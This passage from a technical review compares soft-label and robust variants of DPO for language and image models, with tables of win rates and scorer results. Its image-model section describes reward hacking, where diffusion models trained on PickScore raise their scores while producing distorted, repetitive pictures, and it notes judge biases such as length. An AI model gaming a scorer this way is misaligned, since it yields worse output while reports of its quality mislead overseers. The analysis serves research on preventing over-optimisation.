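If the reference model makes the loser eight times as likely as the winner, a 70:30 preference with β = 1 multiplies the winner's odds by 2.3, so the loser remains 3.4 times as likely. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is 5.4 and the loser is still more likely, but with β = 0.4 the winner is more likely. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 4,800.

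A peak in the wrong place therefore means β is too large for the reference model, and a smaller β would move the peak without worsening the fit. The paper's main illustration, an artificial problem with 100 possible actions, sets β to 1 for every policy. At that β, cDPO recovers the optimal policy under the RLHF objective, so the complaint is about the objective rather than cDPO. However, lowering β affects every pair, including those with large and possibly mistaken values of p̂, and the model may drift to outputs outside the data.

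The third premise concerns decoding. Greedy decoding returns the most likely action when a model makes a single choice among 100, but it may not return the most likely text. Suppose a model begins with "The" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly between two endings. The other 40% of the time, it begins with "A" and always ends the same way. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a text with a probability of 30%, although the text beginning with "A" has a probability of 40%.

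Greedy decoding can also help cDPO. The next table shows a prompt with two possible replies, a 70:30 preference and β = 1. Approval is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the model's reply to the other one.

| Reference model's odds, winner to loser | Winner's share after cDPO | Approval when sampling | Approval with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 1 to 8 | 23% | 39% | 30% |

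With a balanced reference model, greedy decoding always gives the more popular reply, so cDPO does as well as any method could, whereas sampling gives the less popular reply 30% of the time. Greedy decoding does worse than sampling only when the reference model strongly favours the less popular reply. It can therefore reduce or increase the mismatch, depending on the reference model. A sharper distribution than cDPO's is better under sampling too if the aim is the highest average approval. If the aim is to serve both groups, the 70:30 mixture may be the right result, and greedy decoding would remove it.

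Geometric DPO avoids the problem in the second row because it has no target for h. With β = 1, the winner overtakes the loser at h = 2.1. On a 70:30 pair, cDPO never reaches this value, but geometric DPO does if training continues long enough. The paper's argument is therefore that moderate overshooting is useful. That may well be true, but the result then depends on when training stops.

Independent experiments confirm that cDPO tends to generate worse text than DPO. In Cho and colleagues' main comparison of three models on seven benchmarks, cDPO lost to DPO in 18 of 21 cases. It also lost in both of Chowdhury and colleagues' tests. They report that robust DPO kept its lead over the other methods on film reviews at different sampling temperatures, so greedy decoding is unlikely to explain all of cDPO's deficit. But Chowdhury and colleagues used a single smoothing rate for every pair, and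 Cho and colleagues describe their version as label smoothing, which usually also means a single rate. These results show that a low ceiling on all gaps can make the generated text worse. They are weaker evidence against using an accurate p̂ for each pair, especially with a β chosen to suit it.

### Ties as a third outcome

Tie-aware DPO changes the preference model instead of smoothing its labels. In their work on ties, Chen and colleagues replace Bradley–Terry with either of the two models described earlier, and set both so that equal outputs tie half the time. The Rao–Kupper loss for a clear win is then

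L = −log σ(h − ln 3),

and its weight, σ(ln 3 − h), starts at 0.75 instead of DPO's 0.5. For a tie, the loss is the sum of this term and the same term with h reversed, apart from a constant, and its minimum is at h = 0.

At this setting, the Davidson model has a simple interpretation. Its formulas are the same as for two independent judges who each choose the winner with probability σ(h/2). The result is a win if both choose it and a tie if they differ:

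P(win) = σ(h/2)², P(tie) = 2 · σ(h/2) · σ(−h/2).

In the Davidson loss, the weight of a win is σ(−h/2), so it is 0.5 when the gap h is zero and falls more slowly than in DPO as the gap grows. On a tie with a gap of 2, the Davidson loss shrinks the gap with a weight of 0.23 and the Rao–Kupper loss with a weight of 0.67. This fits the narrower spread of gaps that Chen and colleagues measured on tied translations for Rao–Kupper.

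Neither loss naturally represents a 70:30 pair. Someone must label it a win, which gives it no finite target, or a tie, which gives it a target of zero. Chen and colleagues had no human judgements of ties. They used Reddit summaries as well as the automatically scored translations. For the summaries, they first trained a model with DPO, then labelled the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt a tie. Their finding that ties can keep a model closer to the reference without lowering quality therefore applies to outputs of similar measured quality, not to outputs people disagree about.

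### PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, uses neither votes nor a reward model. It judges each label by the gap that the model in training currently has on that pair. First it subtracts a running average of recent gaps from h and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a standardised gap z. Three scores follow, one for each possible state of the label:

correct: a₁ + z/τ₁
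reversed: a₂ − z/τ₁
tied: a₃ − |z|/τ₂.

The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ express how common each state is at the outset, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly the evidence counts. A softmax turns the scores into weights q₁, q₂ and q₃ that add up to 1. The loss is

L = −q₁ · log σ(h) − q₂ · log σ(−h) + q₃ · log(1 + e^|h|).

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, the second is the loss with the label reversed, and the third penalises a gap in either direction. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the gaps mean little at first. It later mixes in this loss for pairs where one state clearly dominates.

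Because the weights for a pair depend on h, training has no fixed stopping point. If the weights were fixed at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss would have its minimum at h = 0.85, as in cDPO with p̂ = 0.7. Instead, as the gap grows relative to other pairs, q₁ approaches 1 and the loss returns to that of DPO. Training treats a pair with a very negative gap as reversed and pushes it further in that direction, so an early mistake by the model can reinforce itself.

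Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with other robust losses in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Its average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 60.5%. The next best method, listed as "rDPO", averaged 55.5%. This may not be the robust DPO described above, because the description of the experiments cites Park and colleagues for it instead of Chowdhury and colleagues. PLC-DPO's lowest win rate in any combination was 41.2%, compared with 12.7% for ROPO, the loss that protects against wrong labels.

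On the unmodified version of UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by an AI judge, PLC-DPO led ROPO by only 60.7% to 59.6%. Its larger advantage elsewhere suggests that it transfers better between datasets when the settings stay the same. When Cho and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons on the Vicuna benchmark against a model trained with DPO on the original labels. ROPO won 56.9%, and no other method won more than 39%. The benchmark has only 80 prompts, so the difference between PLC-DPO and ROPO could be due to chance.

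A reward model judged most of these comparisons. Cho and colleagues repeated some of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and found a similar ranking, with PLC-DPO at 56.8% and ROPO at 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

The weights are only a rough guide to the data. With 5% of labels reversed, PLC-DPO gave the reversed state 27% of the total weight, and with 30% reversed, 47%. Some original labels were probably wrong too, but the method still seems to give the reversed state far too much weight. The weights responded even less to human disagreement. On MultiPref, the average weight of the tied state was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called a tie. PLC-DPO is therefore better understood as a defence against reversed labels than as a way of estimating p̂.

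### Uncertainty-normalised margins

A 70:30 vote doesn't show whether a small difference or a noisy judgement produced the split. Khorasani and colleagues try to separate the two in UNM-DPO, a method from September 2026. They use annotators' ratings of how much better the winner is, and they learn a noise scale q for each prompt. If the ratings "slightly better", "better" and "much better" count as m = 1, 2 and 3, one version of the loss is

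L = −log σ((h − τm) / q),

where τ converts ratings into units of reward. The margin τm shifts the point at which the gap counts as large enough, and q controls how sharply the loss responds around that point. With τ = 1, a pair rated "slightly better" starts with a weight of 0.73 when q = 1 and 0.31 when q = 2. The other version divides only h by q, which means that a noisier prompt requires a wider gap to reach the same margin.

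Khorasani and colleagues restrict q to between 0.5 and 2. Since 1/q acts like the smoothing factor k, a noisy prompt can at most halve the gap, which is what p̂ = 0.75 does in geometric DPO. The loss also has no finite target, and the margin pushes the gap wider than DPO would.

Learning q is difficult because most prompts have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison cannot determine the noise scale, even when the margin is known. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four groups. They use each model to compute the gaps for the group it was not trained on. A small network then learns to predict q from prompt features by fitting these gaps to the margins. Prompts where the gaps fall short of the margin tend to receive a larger q. The shortfall can come from noisy annotation, a difficult task or a weakness in the models,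 so Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that q measures disagreement.

The most successful version also divides each output's log-ratio by its length. The results below are for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as the judge.

| Method | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate against DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
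| Margins and learned q | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length normalisation, q = 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned q | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The learned scale adds about a point without length normalisation and six to nine points with it. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the full method beat the version with q = 1 in 57.7% of cases. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for length, the full method won 21.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The version with q = 1 won 17.8% and DPO won 16.4%.

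These differences are large enough to be interesting, but each result comes from one training run, and Khorasani and colleagues chose the best version partly by its performance on the 400 prompts. The method also needs five extra training runs, which the comparison with DPO leaves out. The experiments do not include geometric DPO or cDPO, so they do not show whether a learned scale is better than a preference probability for each pair.

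### Targets, labels and scorers compared

In the last column, "optional" means that the method needs a scorer only when there are no repeated human votes from which to estimate p̂.

| Method | Finite target for h? | Uses p̂ for each pair? | Needs an external scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | No |
| Geometric DPO | No | Yes | Optional |
| SmPO-Diffusion | No | Yes, scaled by γ | Yes, PickScore |
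| cDPO | Yes, ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) if p̂ < 1 | Yes, or one rate for all pairs | Optional |
| IPO | Yes, 0.5 | No | No |
| Conservative IPO | Yes, (2p̂ − 1)/2 | Yes | Optional |
| Robust DPO | No, for a single label | No, one error rate for all pairs | No |
| Reward distillation | Yes, the scorer's gap | No, uses the gap directly | Yes |
| Tie-aware DPO | Only for ties, 0 | No, a win or a tie | No, if the data marks ties |
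| PLC-DPO | No fixed target | No, uses the model's own gap | No |
| UNM-DPO | No | No, uses strength ratings | No, but needs five auxiliary models |

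## Tests on language models

Hiroki Furuta and colleagues introduced and tested geometric DPO in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). Geometric DPO beat DPO in nearly every comparison, by up to six percentage points. However, the language model PaLM 2-L both supplied the preference probabilities and judged the results, so the tests are better evidence of how that model rates responses than of what people prefer.

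### A problem with 100 actions

The simplest test uses a policy that chooses among 100 numbered actions instead of a language model. Reward is a linear function of the action's number. The 500,000 training examples cluster around actions 20 and 70, and the preferences come from the Bradley–Terry model. Furuta and colleagues fitted a reward with each loss, then multiplied each action's frequency in the data by the exponential of its fitted reward to get a policy. DPO and geometric DPO moved probability to high-reward actions, but the cDPO policy's peak stayed in a low-reward region.

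This difference depends on how the binary labels were made. If each label had been drawn at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, DPO and cDPO would have had the same average loss and, with so much data, almost the same policy. The labels therefore probably always favoured the action with the higher reward. With such labels, DPO exaggerates the differences in reward, which raises the average reward when every label is right. In a dataset with one human vote per pair, some labels may be wrong.

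### Rebuilt datasets

The main tests trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on the rebuilt pairs. Each pair combines a winning response from the original datasets with a new one from PaLM 2-L, a larger model from the same family. There were about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, 44,000 of helpful replies and 42,000 of harmless replies.

Furuta and colleagues built a fourth dataset from the everyday plans in Plasma Plan. Each of its 60,000 pairs has one plan by a person and one by PaLM 2-L. The Skewed version leaves out pairs with p̂ of 0.8 or more. The Stairs version keeps pairs with p̂ from 0.65 to 0.9, with fewer pairs at the higher values. Each version has about half as many pairs as the full set.

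After training, the models answered test prompts with greedy decoding. PaLM 2-L compared each answer with a reference answer written by either PaLM 2-L or GPT-4. The new answer won if PaLM 2-L gave it a probability of at least 50%. The first four columns of results below are for PaLM 2-L's reference answers.

| Method | Reddit | Helpful | Harmless | Plasma Plan | Plasma Plan, against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
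| Starting model | 16.2% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 47.7% | 24.5% |
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| cDPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Geometric DPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 72.4% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 91.1% | 80.4% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Conservative IPO | 19.7% | 90.2% | 81.9% | 55.2% | 30.4% |
| Geometric IPO | 21.9% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58.7% | 31.8% |

Geometric DPO's improvement over DPO was largest on Plasma Plan against GPT-4's answers. On Reddit, it amounted to 24 more wins in 1,000 prompts. Geometric averaging also improved ROPO, for example from 64.1% to 67.1% against GPT-4 on Plasma Plan.

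Plain IPO, which uses no preference probabilities, beat geometric DPO on all three standard datasets but did far worse on Plasma Plan, so the choice of basic loss mattered more than smoothing. IPO's settings may partly explain this reversal. Furuta and colleagues used β = 1 for IPO on the standard datasets and 0.1 on Plasma Plan, which raised its target for the difference in log-ratios from 0.5 to 5.

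cDPO's 35.7% against GPT-4 also looks unusual. When cDPO trained on the Skewed and Stairs versions, which have fewer pairs and less certain labels, it won 44.6% and 46.2%. Against PaLM 2-L's plans, however, the full dataset gave cDPO its best result. cDPO was worse than DPO in all these comparisons, but the size of its deficit varied a great deal.

Each result comes from a single training run. If we treat the results for each method as independent, the six-point lead on Plasma Plan's 861 test prompts is almost three standard errors, and the lead on Reddit is about 1.4. Furuta and colleagues report p < 0.01 for all the main comparisons on a paired test. Neither calculation measures how much the ranking would change with another random seed. With Google's open Gemma models, geometric DPO again beat DPO on Plasma Plan, by 60.9% to 57.1% with Gemma-2B and by 82.6% to 79.6% with Gemma-7B. It also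 led on the Skewed and Stairs versions.

### The original pairs

The gains shrank when Furuta and colleagues used the original pairs with PaLM 2-L's labels.

| Dataset and reference answers | Geometric DPO's lead over DPO, rebuilt pairs | Lead, original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, PaLM 2-L | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Reddit, GPT-4 | 0.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Helpful, PaLM 2-L | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
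| Helpful, GPT-4 | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
| Harmless, PaLM 2-L | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Harmless, GPT-4 | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |

PaLM 2-L labelled most of the original Reddit and helpfulness pairs either above 0.95 or between 0.5 and 0.55. With these labels, geometric DPO works much like a filter, almost ignoring the pairs near 0.5 and treating the rest much as DPO does at the same β. Training DPO without the pairs near 0.5 would show how much of the remaining gain comes from filtering alone.

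Training on more uncertain pairs did not always produce a better model. On Reddit, ordinary DPO trained on the original pairs beat PaLM 2-L's summaries 22.9% of the time, compared with 19.3% for geometric DPO trained on the rebuilt pairs. Many of the rebuilt Reddit pairs had labels just above 0.5, which may have given the models little to learn from. On the Anthropic dialogues, both methods did better against PaLM 2-L's answers when trained on the rebuilt pairs, but DPO's win rate against GPT-4's answers on helpfulness was slightly lower (16.2%, compared with 17.9% with the original pairs).

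cDPO was also much closer to geometric DPO on the original pairs. Against the winning responses in the datasets, it won 65.8% on Reddit and 77.8% on Harmless, compared with 66.1% and 78.0% for geometric DPO, and it beat DPO on both.

### Reward gaps during training

Furuta and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to less over-optimisation. They tracked the implicit reward gap and the log-ratios of winners and losers during training on Plasma Plan and the harmlessness dialogues. DPO pushed both log-ratios down sharply while the gap kept widening. Compared with DPO, cDPO changed the log-ratios less and geometric DPO widened the gap more slowly.

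The gap does grow more slowly, but the smoothing factor would cause this whether or not the outputs improved. Stopping DPO early also gives a smaller gap, and a model with no DPO training has a gap of zero. cDPO did not do better than DPO, which suggests that a smaller change is not enough to produce better text.

The gap also doesn't show where the rest of the probability has gone. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives equal probability to three outputs: the winner, the loser and a very bad one. If training changes these probabilities to 60%, 20% and 20%, the gap is 1.1. If it changes them to 15%, 10% and 75%, the gap is only 0.4, but the model usually produces the very bad output.

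*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, in real training runs, larger differences in log-likelihood between better and worse responses did not correspond to higher win rates, and the model that separated the two most was not the best. This is a reason not to reward large gaps, but it doesn't mean that a small gap indicates quality.

Furuta and colleagues themselves argue that a falling probability for the winner is not always harmful in open-ended tasks, because the model has to lower the probability of both known responses to find better ones. This seems plausible, but it makes DPO's falling log-ratios weaker evidence of over-optimisation.

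Measuring quality as the model moves away from the reference, as Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues did, would give stronger evidence. Furuta and colleagues' main results cover only one selected version of each model. They saved a version every 200 steps and considered the last four before outputs began to exceed the length limit, or the last four of the run if that never happened. They then used PaLM 2-L to choose the best one. The results therefore leave out any later decline in quality. The length cutoff also suggests that training could make the outputs much longer, which may itself be a form of over-optimisation.

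The paper also proves, under two assumptions, that geometric DPO comes closer to the optimal policy than DPO does. The first is that DPO overestimates differences in reward. The second is that smoothing multiplies each learned difference by exactly 2p − 1, where p is the true preference probability. For a 70:30 pair, the true gap is 0.85, so if DPO learned a gap of 1.5, geometric DPO would learn 0.6, which is closer. But the second assumption already contains most of what needs to be proved, and it did not hold in the earlier calculation for separate pairs, where a 70:30 pair eventually had a wider gap under smoothing than under a binary label.

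### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

A model trained with DPO can also predict which output in a pair is better, from the sign of h. Furuta and colleagues tested this on pairs of plans, with one plan by PaLM 2-L and the other by a person, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They used PaLM 2-L's judgements as the correct answers. DPO predicted correctly for 94.0% of the pairs with human plans, which resembled its training data. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% with GPT-4's plans and 66.3% with GPT-3.5's. Geometric DPO's accuracy fell less, and cDPO was the most accurate on average.

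One explanation is that DPO had learned to recognise who wrote a plan. Every training pair contained one human plan and one by PaLM 2-L, so differences in style could often predict the label. Those differences would be less useful with plans by GPT-4. The unfamiliar pairs may also have been harder, since many labels in the test sets had moderate confidence. However, cDPO's higher average accuracy suggests that DPO could have avoided some of its errors.

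This is the paper's best evidence that DPO learned preferences that transfer poorly. But of the three methods, cDPO predicted preferences on unfamiliar pairs most accurately, and the model trained with it produced the worst plans, so higher accuracy on those pairs did not mean better text.

### The choice of β and noisy labels

The comparison also depends on β. In the sweep on Plasma Plan, which covered values from 0.1 to 0.5, DPO did best at 0.1 and geometric DPO at 0.3. Since 0.1 was the lowest value tested, DPO might have done even better with a smaller β.

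*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) later compared nine combinations of β and learning rate on Qwen3 models of five sizes, and found that the best combination could change with the preference data. On UltraFeedback, the best overall result always came from the highest learning rate tested, and for models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters it also came from the highest β, so even a fairly careful sweep can miss the best setting.

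Furuta and colleagues also tested whether smoothing protects against wrong labels. They reversed a share of the Plasma Plan labels at random, and separately averaged each soft label with its reverse. The table gives win rates against PaLM 2-L's plans.

| Noise rate, ε | DPO, reversed labels | cDPO, reversed labels | Geometric DPO, reversed labels | Geometric DPO, averaged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
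| 0 | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| 0.2 | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| 0.3 | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 81.8% |

Geometric DPO scored higher than DPO at every noise rate, but it was not more robust to label noise. With 30% of labels reversed, DPO lost 3.6 points and geometric DPO lost 4.4, so geometric DPO's lead narrowed from 2.3 points to 1.5.

Averaging the labels replaces p̂ with (1 − ε)p̂ + ε(1 − p̂), which multiplies the smoothing factor by 1 − 2ε. If this applies to every pair, setting ε = 0.3 has the same effect as keeping the clean labels and lowering β from 0.3 to 0.12. The last column would then be another β sweep, with no wrong labels.

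### Online training and conflicting aims

In another experiment on Plasma Plan, the model generated two new responses to each prompt during training and learned from preference labels for each pair. The labels came either from a separate reward model or from the model's own implied probability, σ(h). Geometric DPO did best with both kinds of label. With the model's own labels, DPO made the results worse, which is unsurprising because DPO treats even a 51:49 preference as certain.

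Self-labelling can only strengthen preferences that the model has already acquired, a limit that smoothing makes more visible. At the reference model, h is zero for every pair, so every label is 0.5 and the gradient of geometric DPO is zero.

Another test combined the helpfulness and harmlessness data, which sometimes conflict because the first encourages detailed answers and the second brief refusals. Geometric DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L's answers was 74.1% on helpfulness and 73.7% on harmlessness, compared with 72.7% and 72.4% for cDPO and 71.6% and 70.3% for DPO. Both soft-label methods beat DPO, so cDPO's poor results elsewhere may depend on the data as well as the loss.

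### One judge in several roles

PaLM 2-L wrote one response in every rebuilt pair, labelled the pairs, chose the final version of each model and judged the models' answers. On Plasma Plan, labelling and evaluation used the same prompt. PaLM 2-L also judged the comparisons that used GPT-4's answers as references.

This arrangement favours soft labels. DPO learns only which response PaLM 2-L prefers, while geometric DPO also learns how strongly. A method with more information about the judge should get higher scores from it, even if the extra information has little to do with what people want.

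Furuta and colleagues compared the judge's choices with people's on 861 pairs of plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, and the choices matched 81.3% of the time. If the disagreements were random errors by the judge, they would make differences between methods look smaller, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 6. Shared biases are a greater concern because training can exploit them.

Length is an obvious candidate because the judge's instructions for Plasma Plan ask for a plan that is "complete" and "informative", which could favour longer plans. In the paper's two examples, geometric DPO's plans have 7 and 11 steps, DPO's have 6 and 8, and cDPO's have 3 and 6. Two examples are weak evidence, but a small, consistent difference in length could also explain why the geometric methods won about 70% of direct comparisons while leading by only a few points against fixed references.

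Training used no human vote shares, and a judge's confidence is a poor substitute for them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that annotators marked only 1,712 of the 41,844 judgements in MultiPref as "not confident" or "random guess". Annotators still favoured different replies in 39% of that dataset's pairs, so people can evidently be confident and disagree. That paper's method instead weights each pair based on agreement between annotators and their estimated reliability, so human votes of the kind geometric DPO needs are already in use.

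AI judges also differ about which preferences are strongest. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared two preference pairs at a time and chose the one with the clearer preference. Excluding ties, it chose the pair with the larger score difference in UltraFeedback 75.4% of the time. The UltraFeedback scores also come from a language model, so a different judge could give many pairs quite different smoothing factors.

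### Later comparisons

The closest later test comes from He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, who gave each pair its own β inside the logistic function. Three language models rated how large the difference between two responses was and how confident they were in it, both from 0 to 1. The product s then set

β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 · s.

This is the geometric DPO loss with a base β of 0.3 and a smoothing factor between 0.1 and 1, so every pair keeps some influence. The least certain pairs count as if p̂ were 0.55.

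He, Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. They compared their method with DPO at the best of three β values, and with a control that drew β at random for each pair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Model | Starting model | Random β for each pair | DPO, best β | Rated β, all judges combined | Rated β, best version |
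|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.0% | 39.4% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7% | – | 32.6% | – | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The ratings did better than random values on all three models where the two were compared, so they carried useful information. They did not clearly improve on a well-chosen single β. The combined version scored lower than DPO on every model where both have results. The best version beat DPO on two of four models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, but it was chosen from many combinations of judge and prompt by its score on the same benchmark.

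He, Zhou and colleagues did not include geometric DPO in their tests, and Cho and colleagues did not include it in their comparison of robust losses. Results reported elsewhere for "GDPO" may be for group distributional preference optimisation, an unrelated method from *No Preference Left Behind* (2024).

Evidence on soft labels more generally is mixed. *ADPO* (2025) compared soft and hard labels in 12 artificial settings with ten random seeds each, using DPO and a variant of it. Hard labels did best in seven settings, including most of those with heavy noise. Soft labels did best in five, including most of those where the data changed between training and testing. A 7:5 split is no evidence that either is better overall. The result under heavy noise conflicts with the usual argument for smoothing, but the paper's explanation is reasonable: when errors are frequent but random, a hard label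 gives a stronger signal, and the errors partly cancel.

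## Tests on image models

Image generators also over-optimise, often visibly. As training continues, a scorer may rate the pictures more highly while they become distorted, drift towards one style, or become nearly identical. Papers on image models usually call this reward hacking, because the model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scorer. SmPO-Diffusion, the main test of smoothed preferences on images, aims to reduce this problem. It improves scores, but most of the improvement comes from a second component unrelated to smoothing.

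### Distorted, uniform and altered pictures

In *SEE-DPO*, Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2025) observed reward hacking in D3PO, a version of DPO that treats each denoising step as a separate decision. D3PO generates new pictures during training and uses PickScore to choose the winners. The score dropped at first as the pictures got worse, then climbed steeply while they deteriorated further and became noisy and repetitive. Pictures from a related method, SPO, also got worse, but their scores fell and stayed low.

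Shekhar and colleagues also measured variety by comparing one picture for each of 500 prompts with ten others from the same prompt.

| Model | Pixel difference (higher = more varied) | Structural similarity (lower = more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, before training | 0.375 | 0.210 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| D3PO | 0.246 | 0.419 |
| D3PO with SEE | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| SPO | 0.445 | 0.167 |

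D3PO reduced the pixel difference between images by a third, while Diffusion-DPO hardly changed it. SPO's images appear more varied than the original model's, but noise also raises these measures of variety.

The remedy in the fourth row, self-entropy enhancement (SEE), rewards a model for spreading its probability over more pictures. If η sets the size of this reward, the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes, up to a constant,

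β(1 + η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref^(1/(1+η))).

Training then keeps the model close to a flattened version of the reference model. If the reference model produces two kinds of picture 90% and 10% of the time, η = 3 changes these shares to 63% and 37%. In D3PO, this restored a little under half of the lost pixel difference and raised the ImageReward score from −0.21 to 0.00. The labels stay binary, so a method can recover some variety without smoothing preferences.

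Shekhar and colleagues saw neither failure in Diffusion-DPO and suggest that its training set of more than 800,000 examples prevented both. D3PO and SPO used only 4,000 prompts, but they also learned from a scorer's choices among new pictures, whereas Diffusion-DPO learned from people's choices among fixed ones. Either difference could explain the result.

A later study found slower damage in Diffusion-DPO as well. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tracked the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated pictures are closer to those of real photographs. Over about 2,000 steps of Diffusion-DPO, the PickScore, aesthetic and ImageReward scores kept rising, but so did FID. Pictures from the same prompt were also less varied than under the paper's own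 method, APO, and this difference widened during training.

APO penalises denoising errors more heavily in the directions where the reference model's prediction is most sensitive, because changes in those directions tend to lead away from natural pictures. APO lowered the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 20 to 16.65. It also uses binary labels.

Rising scores with a rising FID are the best available sign of over-optimisation in Diffusion-DPO, but a change of style can raise FID just as damage to the images can. If people prefer illustrations to photographs, a model that learns this preference will have a higher FID even if every picture improves.

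Lu and colleagues noticed that their training could make a model draw overly feminised figures from neutral prompts. They attribute this to stereotypes in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Smoothing is unlikely to correct the problem, because PickScore was trained on people's choices from the same dataset and may have the same bias.

### Inverting the generation process

Diffusion-DPO uses random noise in place of the path by which the model would have generated a picture. The second component of SmPO-Diffusion estimates this path by running the generation process backwards.

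This is possible with denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), a way of generating pictures in which every step is deterministic. A noisy picture x_t and the slightly cleaner x_(t−1) that follows it satisfy

x_t = a · x_(t−1) + b · ε_θ(x_t),

where a and b depend only on the amounts of noise at the two steps. Going backwards, the program knows x_(t−1) and wants x_t, but the formula needs the network's prediction at x_t. Ordinary DDIM inversion uses the prediction at x_(t−1) instead. This works well when the steps are small, because neighbouring predictions are then similar, but many small steps for every training picture would take too long.

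Lu and colleagues use at most nine larger steps and then correct the result with ReNoise, which feeds the estimate of x_t to the network and repeats the last step with the new prediction. Suppose a picture is a single number, with x_(t−1) = 1, a = 1, b = 0.5 and a network that always predicts 0.6 times its input. The exact x_t is 1.43. Inversion alone gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.30, and one correction gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 1.39.

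The rest of the loss keeps its form. The network's prediction target changes from random noise to the noise that leads from the original picture x₀ to the estimated x_t, which is (x_t − √ᾱ_t · x₀) / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

Inversion does not depend on smoothing. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used DDIM inversion with ordinary binary labels and no reward model, and reports that training converged more than twice as fast as with Diffusion-DPO.

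### Scores, human judges and training time

Lu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on the 851,293 Pick-a-Pic pairs. They compared SmPO-Diffusion with Diffusion-DPO and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on the winning picture from each pair. They also included Diffusion-KTO, which learns from single pictures marked good or bad, and MaPO, which learns from pairs without a reference model.

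Five automatic scorers rated the images. PickScore and HPSv2.1 predict human preferences, ImageReward and an aesthetic classifier rate quality, and CLIP measures how well an image fits its prompt. The reported scores are medians over 3,200 prompts from HPD v2.

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, original | 22.75 | 28.45 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 38.36 |
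| SDXL, SFT | 22.17 | 28.39 | 0.76 | 5.99 | 37.66 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 23.13 | 30.06 | 1.18 | 6.11 | 38.86 |
| SDXL, MaPO | 22.81 | 29.11 | 1.22 | 6.31 | 38.17 |
| SDXL, SmPO-Diffusion | 23.62 | 32.53 | 1.33 | 6.26 | 38.88 |
| SD1.5, original | 20.83 | 23.61 | −0.08 | 5.39 | 34.71 |
| SD1.5, SFT | 21.64 | 28.60 | 0.74 | 5.73 | 36.24 |
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.19 | 5.53 | 35.58 |
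| SD1.5, Diffusion-KTO | 21.54 | 28.28 | 0.71 | 5.69 | 35.92 |
| SD1.5, SmPO-Diffusion | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.89 | 5.83 | 37.19 |

SmPO-Diffusion has the highest score in every column except the aesthetic score on SDXL. The size of its lead depends heavily on the scorer. Against Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, it won 86.7% of comparisons according to HPSv2.1 but 50.5% according to CLIP. PickScore was also used to produce the labels, so it is not an independent measure.

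Diffusion-DPO is a weak baseline on SD1.5. SFT did better on all five scorers, even though it doesn't use the losing pictures. SmPO-Diffusion leads Diffusion-DPO by 4.20 on HPSv2.1 but leads SFT by only 0.71. On SDXL, SFT did worse than Diffusion-DPO and made the original model worse.

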